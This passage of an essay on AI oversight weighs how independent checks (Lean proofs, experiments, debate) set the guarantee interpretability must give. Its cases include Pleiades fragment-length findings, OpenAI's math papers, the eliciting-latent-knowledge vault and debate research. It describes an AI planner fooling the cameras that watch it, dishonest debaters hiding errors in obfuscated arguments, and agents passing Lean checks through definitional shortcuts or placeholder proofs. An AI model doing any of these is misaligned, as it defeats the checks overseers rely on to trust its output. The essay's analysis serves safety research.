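*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA sequences and methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. Its largest version has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The training samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

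Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades represents both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Since a model can represent something without using it, Goodfire then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and estimated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, while work on fragment length had mostly concerned cancer.

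To test the idea, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades, using measurements of fragment length. Goodfire computed seven measures in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when it resampled the training data. It then tried this classifier on 25 people from a separate study, and built others in the same way from the signals that earlier research had favored.

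| Signals in the simple classifier | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result is some evidence that fragment length helps predict Alzheimer's in this group. It's weak evidence that length works better than methylation, because the intervals overlap so much. The combined classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't detect just any brain disease. But length might still reflect something else about the patients or how the samples were collected. Goodfire acknowledges this and adds that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

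According to Goodfire, its researchers worked inside Prima Mente's team, so the people who proposed the hypothesis also tested it. Their report says that validation on larger groups was under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a generous description of a hypothesis tested on 25 people.

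The method didn't guarantee that the nine features really stood for fragment length, and it didn't need to for this purpose, because a classifier built only on length would probably have failed on new patients if the label had been badly wrong. Interpretability narrowed many possible signals to one to test, which Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage", and the patients' diagnoses supplied the correct answers for the test. The concepts in the chess study had also passed a test on another network, but the correct answers there still came from AlphaZero.

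Goodfire doesn't report how well the full Pleiades classifier does on the same 25 people, so it is unknown how much of its performance the simple classifier recovered. Unlike AlphaZero, Pleiades is not clearly better than human experts. Goodfire describes its accuracy as comparable to that of leading blood protein tests.

Biologists also already knew how to measure the length of a DNA fragment. Studying the model suggested that fragment length might matter for a disease where few people had thought to look at it. This is useful, but in the miasma example it would be like learning that outbreaks depend on how crowded a party is, which could lead people toward the virus without showing that viruses exist. Goodfire could label the nine features because they matched something researchers had already measured. If a feature had tracked something nobody measures, the same procedure would have left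 it unlabeled or given it the name of the closest known quantity.

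## How the means of checking a claim set the guarantee it needs

Goodfire could publish its hypothesis about DNA fragments without proving that it had interpreted Pleiades correctly, because the patients' diagnoses offered a separate test, which the owner of the vault doesn't have. People who want a worst-case guarantee and people who would settle for much less often have different uses in mind, and they can resolve part of their dispute by saying how someone would catch a false claim.

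Suppose a method extracts 1,000 claims from a model, and 200 of them are true. A good check passes 95% of true claims and 1% of false ones. It accepts 190 true claims and 8 false ones, so 96% of the accepted claims are true. A poor check passes the same share of true claims but half of the false ones. Applied to the same 1,000 claims, it accepts 190 true claims and 400 false ones, so only 32% of the accepted claims are true.

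The calculation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of true claims for each false one:

$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of true claims that pass}}{\text{share of false claims that pass}}$$

Passing the good check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 95, and passing the poor one multiplies them by 1.9. These factors determine how accurate the extraction method itself must be for 96% of accepted claims to be true.

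| False claims that pass | Accepted claims that are true, if 20% were true to begin with | Share that must be true to begin with, for 96% at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 20% |
| 10% | 70% | 71% |
| 50% | 32% | 93% |
| 95% (no better than no check) | 20% | 96% |

These pass rates have to hold for the claims people actually check. As with selection among plans, a search for claims that pass will tend to find the false ones that the check misses. The right target depends on how much harm a false claim would do and to whom, so 96% isn't right for every use.

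### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

Mathematics can come closest to the top row. Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as code, and a small program checks that each step follows the rules of logic. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the intended claim, it hardly matters where the proof came from. A method that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would waste computing time, but it wouldn't mislead anyone because Lean would reject the failed proofs.

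On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from a model it hadn't made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

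One of the formalized results is that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but according to Leech and colleagues the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked the Lean proof, so a mathematician can be confident that the result is true after reading only the formal statement.

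The unformalized results still need expert readers. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, and it revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

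Errors can also spread from one paper to another. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation has a solution in fractions, and Leech and colleagues point out that this proof depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If the proof's own argument and those two results each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three were sound would be about 73%.

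A false theorem wastes time, mostly that of mathematicians who had no part in producing it, but it rarely injures anyone. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. If a result has a Lean proof, the extraction method needs to guarantee almost nothing. For the rest, the method must be right often enough to make reading the manuscripts worthwhile.

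This division may not last, because formalizing is becoming much faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. A manuscript about hyperbolic geometry requires a certain object to be two-dimensional, and the formal version leaves out this requirement, an omission noted in its documentation. Such an omission can matter a great deal, because a theorem that an object with certain properties exists becomes easier to prove when one of the properties is dropped.

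Such errors are common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that were formalized by hand and then reviewed. AI audits later found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the audits found that the theorem was false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger repository of 3,604 formal statements had merged 511 fixes for statements that didn't express the intended claim.

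AI systems can also help with this, but they are a much weaker check than Lean. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 cases from real projects and asked six language models whether the formal version matched the original. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "no match". The benchmark's answers also came partly from an AI system, with a person reviewing the uncertain cases. So the reliability of a verified theorem depends mostly on how well somebody has read its statement. The nine lines about the zeta function are easy to read, but reading gets hard when a statement relies on dozens of new definitions.

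Selection makes the problem worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that passed Lean's check on 34 of 71 tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list everything a proof assumes, but a bad definition is harder to catch because it breaks no rules.

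### Trust without understanding

A model produced OpenAI's manuscripts, and people could find out whether they were right without interpreting its activations. If a model's findings are easy to check, people don't need to interpret the model to trust them, though they may still need to in order to understand them.

Checking a theorem in Lean doesn't check the written explanation people will read, which still needs human review. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this point in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which examines an earlier OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow that came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. The two proofs differ in places. At one point, the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof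 is wrong.

They also show that a Lean proof can be valid even when the informal argument it is supposed to formalize is wrong. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. It factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have learned the wrong factors.

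The Lean proofs themselves may not help much. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. Human mathematicians usually introduce an intermediate claim because it is useful in the proof, so a reader who expected the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs to show the main ideas would often be disappointed.

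In principle, a microscope could show which ideas the model used to find a proof. Mathematicians could also ask the model for a clearer explanation, and there is no evidence yet that studying its internals would teach them more. The independent group that advised OpenAI on the release called publication a first step toward human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

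Checking a claim also doesn't reveal what somebody left out. OpenAI published results on 372 problems but not on the thousands its model failed to solve, which Sutherland thinks it should also release. Experts told Scientific American that two results from an earlier OpenAI announcement used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A correct proof can still give a false impression of what is new if it leaves out such citations. Omissions could be more serious in medicine, where a model might supply ten true claims about a drug's benefits and none about its side effects, and a biologist who tested all ten would find nothing wrong.

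### Cheap experiments and expensive ones

A laboratory experiment is usually a weaker check than Lean, but people can repeat it. An experiment that detects 80% of true claims and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones would confirm 160 true and 40 false claims out of the 1,000, so 80% of the confirmed claims would be true. Repeating it on those 200 claims would leave 128 true and 2 false, raising the share of true claims to 98%. This works only if the errors in the two runs are independent. If a contaminated chemical caused the false results the first time, it may do so again.

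When experiments are cheap, a laboratory that tests a false claim loses a few days and some materials, and the people who chose to trust the model bear that loss themselves. The extraction method therefore needs only a reasonable success rate, which can be much lower than 96%. If each test costs \$500 and one claim in five is true, the laboratory spends \$2,500 for every true claim it tests. Whether that's a good price depends on the value of the discovery.

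Drug trials are different because they are slow and nobody can afford to run a thousand of them. Suppose a company can test only three of the claims. If 20% are true and it picks at random, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is true. If 60% are true, the chance rises to 94%. Testing false claims also affects patients, since some take a drug that doesn't work or harms them, and others wait longer for one that works.

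The method then needs a known error rate on claims of the same kind, ideally from completed trials. It should also flag any claim unlike those earlier ones. Here a microscope may be more useful than an oracle, which might only predict that a drug will slow a disease. If researchers can find a reason for this in the model, such as that the drug blocks a particular protein, they can test that step cheaply in cells before involving any patients. Their reading of the model may be wrong, but they can run several cheap tests that could expose the error instead of one expensive test.

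Some experiments would be easy to run but are too dangerous. Testing the claim that a mutation would help a virus spread, for example, might require making the virus. People then have to rely on indirect evidence, so they need almost as strong a guarantee from the extraction method as they would if no test existed.

Better checking doesn't prevent the misuse of a true claim. If a model contains an easy recipe for a poison, confirming that the recipe works makes it more dangerous. The people harmed would be those who never saw the claim, and even a perfect extraction method wouldn't protect them. Somebody has to decide who may see such knowledge, or whether to extract it at all.

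### Forecasts and policies

People can't repeat a war, an election or a national reform to see whether a forecast was right for the right reasons, and the outcome of one forecast is very weak evidence about the method behind it. Suppose a method is right either 90% or 70% of the time. One correct forecast favors the higher accuracy by only 9 to 7, while 18 correct forecasts out of 20 favor it by about 10 to 1. A track record on many similar questions can therefore be a good check on a method.

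Policies are harder to check than forecasts, because people see only what happens under the policy they choose. A model might predict that unemployment will be 5% with a new tax and 8% without it. If the government introduces the tax and unemployment is 5%, the prediction about the alternative remains untested. A policy that works can also seem to confirm a false theory. People who blamed malaria on bad air could drain a marsh and see fewer cases, because draining it removed the standing water where mosquitoes breed. But their theory would have led them to underestimate the value of mosquito nets.

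A false claim behind a policy harms everyone the policy affects, including people who opposed it. Policymakers should therefore want an error rate measured on past questions that people chose before seeing the answers, and an extraction method that can answer "unknown" when a new question is unlike those past questions. They also need the model's account of causes to be right, because the choice between two policies depends on it. They can rely less on the model if they first try the policy on a small scale. If the policy would be hard to reverse, they should demand a lower error rate, and resolved forecasts about ordinary matters may not be enough to support it, however many there are.

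### When the observations are in doubt

In the vault, the plan that deceives the owner also defeats the owner's check, which is to watch the camera. If the camera will show a diamond whether or not somebody has stolen the real one, the claim "the diamond is safe" passes the check as often when it is false as when it is true. The check leaves the odds unchanged, as in the last row of the table, so the extraction method has to supply all the assurance.

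Another sensor helps as long as the plan doesn't corrupt it too. Christiano and colleagues mention having many cameras watch one another, which would make it harder to tamper with all of them at once. But each new sensor is one more thing for a planner to defeat. They want to remove the vault AI's incentive to tamper with the sensors by asking the predictor directly. If the diamond were stolen, the owner would need only a trustworthy "no" when asking whether it is there, not an account of the theft.

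The harm may be far greater than the loss of a diamond. In ARC's example of an AI-run factory that might be making weapons, people who never used the system could die. The case for something close to a worst-case guarantee is strongest here, because the harm is large, nobody can check the claim, and a planner is searching for plans that look good.

The last of these conditions matters as much as the other two. If nobody were searching for ways to fool the camera, and it failed undetectably in only one vault in 10,000, the owner could believe the camera and be right 99.99% of the time without reading the predictor. Microscope AI avoids the search by not letting the model choose plans, though somebody else may still deploy a system that chooses them.

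Even a microscope user faces some claims of this kind. A model of scientific papers may represent which results are fraudulent, including frauds that nobody will ever detect. The model's behavior also can't confirm that it isn't searching for plans, since a model that hid such a search might behave the same way.

### Debate between AI systems

Many claims are harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than an undetectable theft. People could check them with enough time or expertise. Debate is a proposal for using AI systems to supply some of both. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. If one system gives an argument with 1,000 steps, the other can single out one step as the weakest, and the judge checks only that step.

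"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can check only short calculations can use one untrusted advisor to settle questions whose answers have a short proof. If two advisors debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an enormous amount of time. Real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes, so the proposal also needs experiments.

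Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story, and the judges answered questions about it without reading it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one.

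If human judges made the same share of errors on true and false claims, they would accept 88% of the true ones and 12% of the false ones after a debate like this. Of the 1,000 extracted claims, they would accept 176 true ones and 96 false ones, so 65% of the accepted claims would be true. Judges without a debate would accept 120 true claims and 320 false ones, so 27% would be true. Debate would be a large improvement, but people would still need a better extraction method or another check before acting on anything important.

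The benefit of debate also depends on the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate consistently beat a single advisor who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and logic.

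A more basic difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible and neither side knows which step is wrong. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, the honest debater has a 0.1% chance of picking it by guessing. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge cannot use this objection to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

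In recent work on AI-written proofs, whether an error was caught depended on which system checked the proof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and another OpenAI system, Codex, reviewed it. A separate checking tool called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. A debate can fail in the same way if the opponent overlooks an error, though these reviews weren't debates.

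*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a partial solution. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the exact mistake. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. This result assumes that the conclusion is stable, meaning it doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities. A long mathematical proof, in which one false step invalidates the conclusion, may not satisfy this assumption, but Lean can check every step of such a proof.

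For a drug or a policy, debate could help people find the weak point in a complicated argument and decide which part to test. It is much less useful for the vault. A debater might say that the plan exploits an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera, and the judge could check this if somebody could demonstrate the effect on another camera. But if every test the judge can run gives the same result whether or not the diamond is there, the debate reaches a step that the judge can't check. And if the debaters can't put into words what the predictor has inferred, neither of them will mention the theft.
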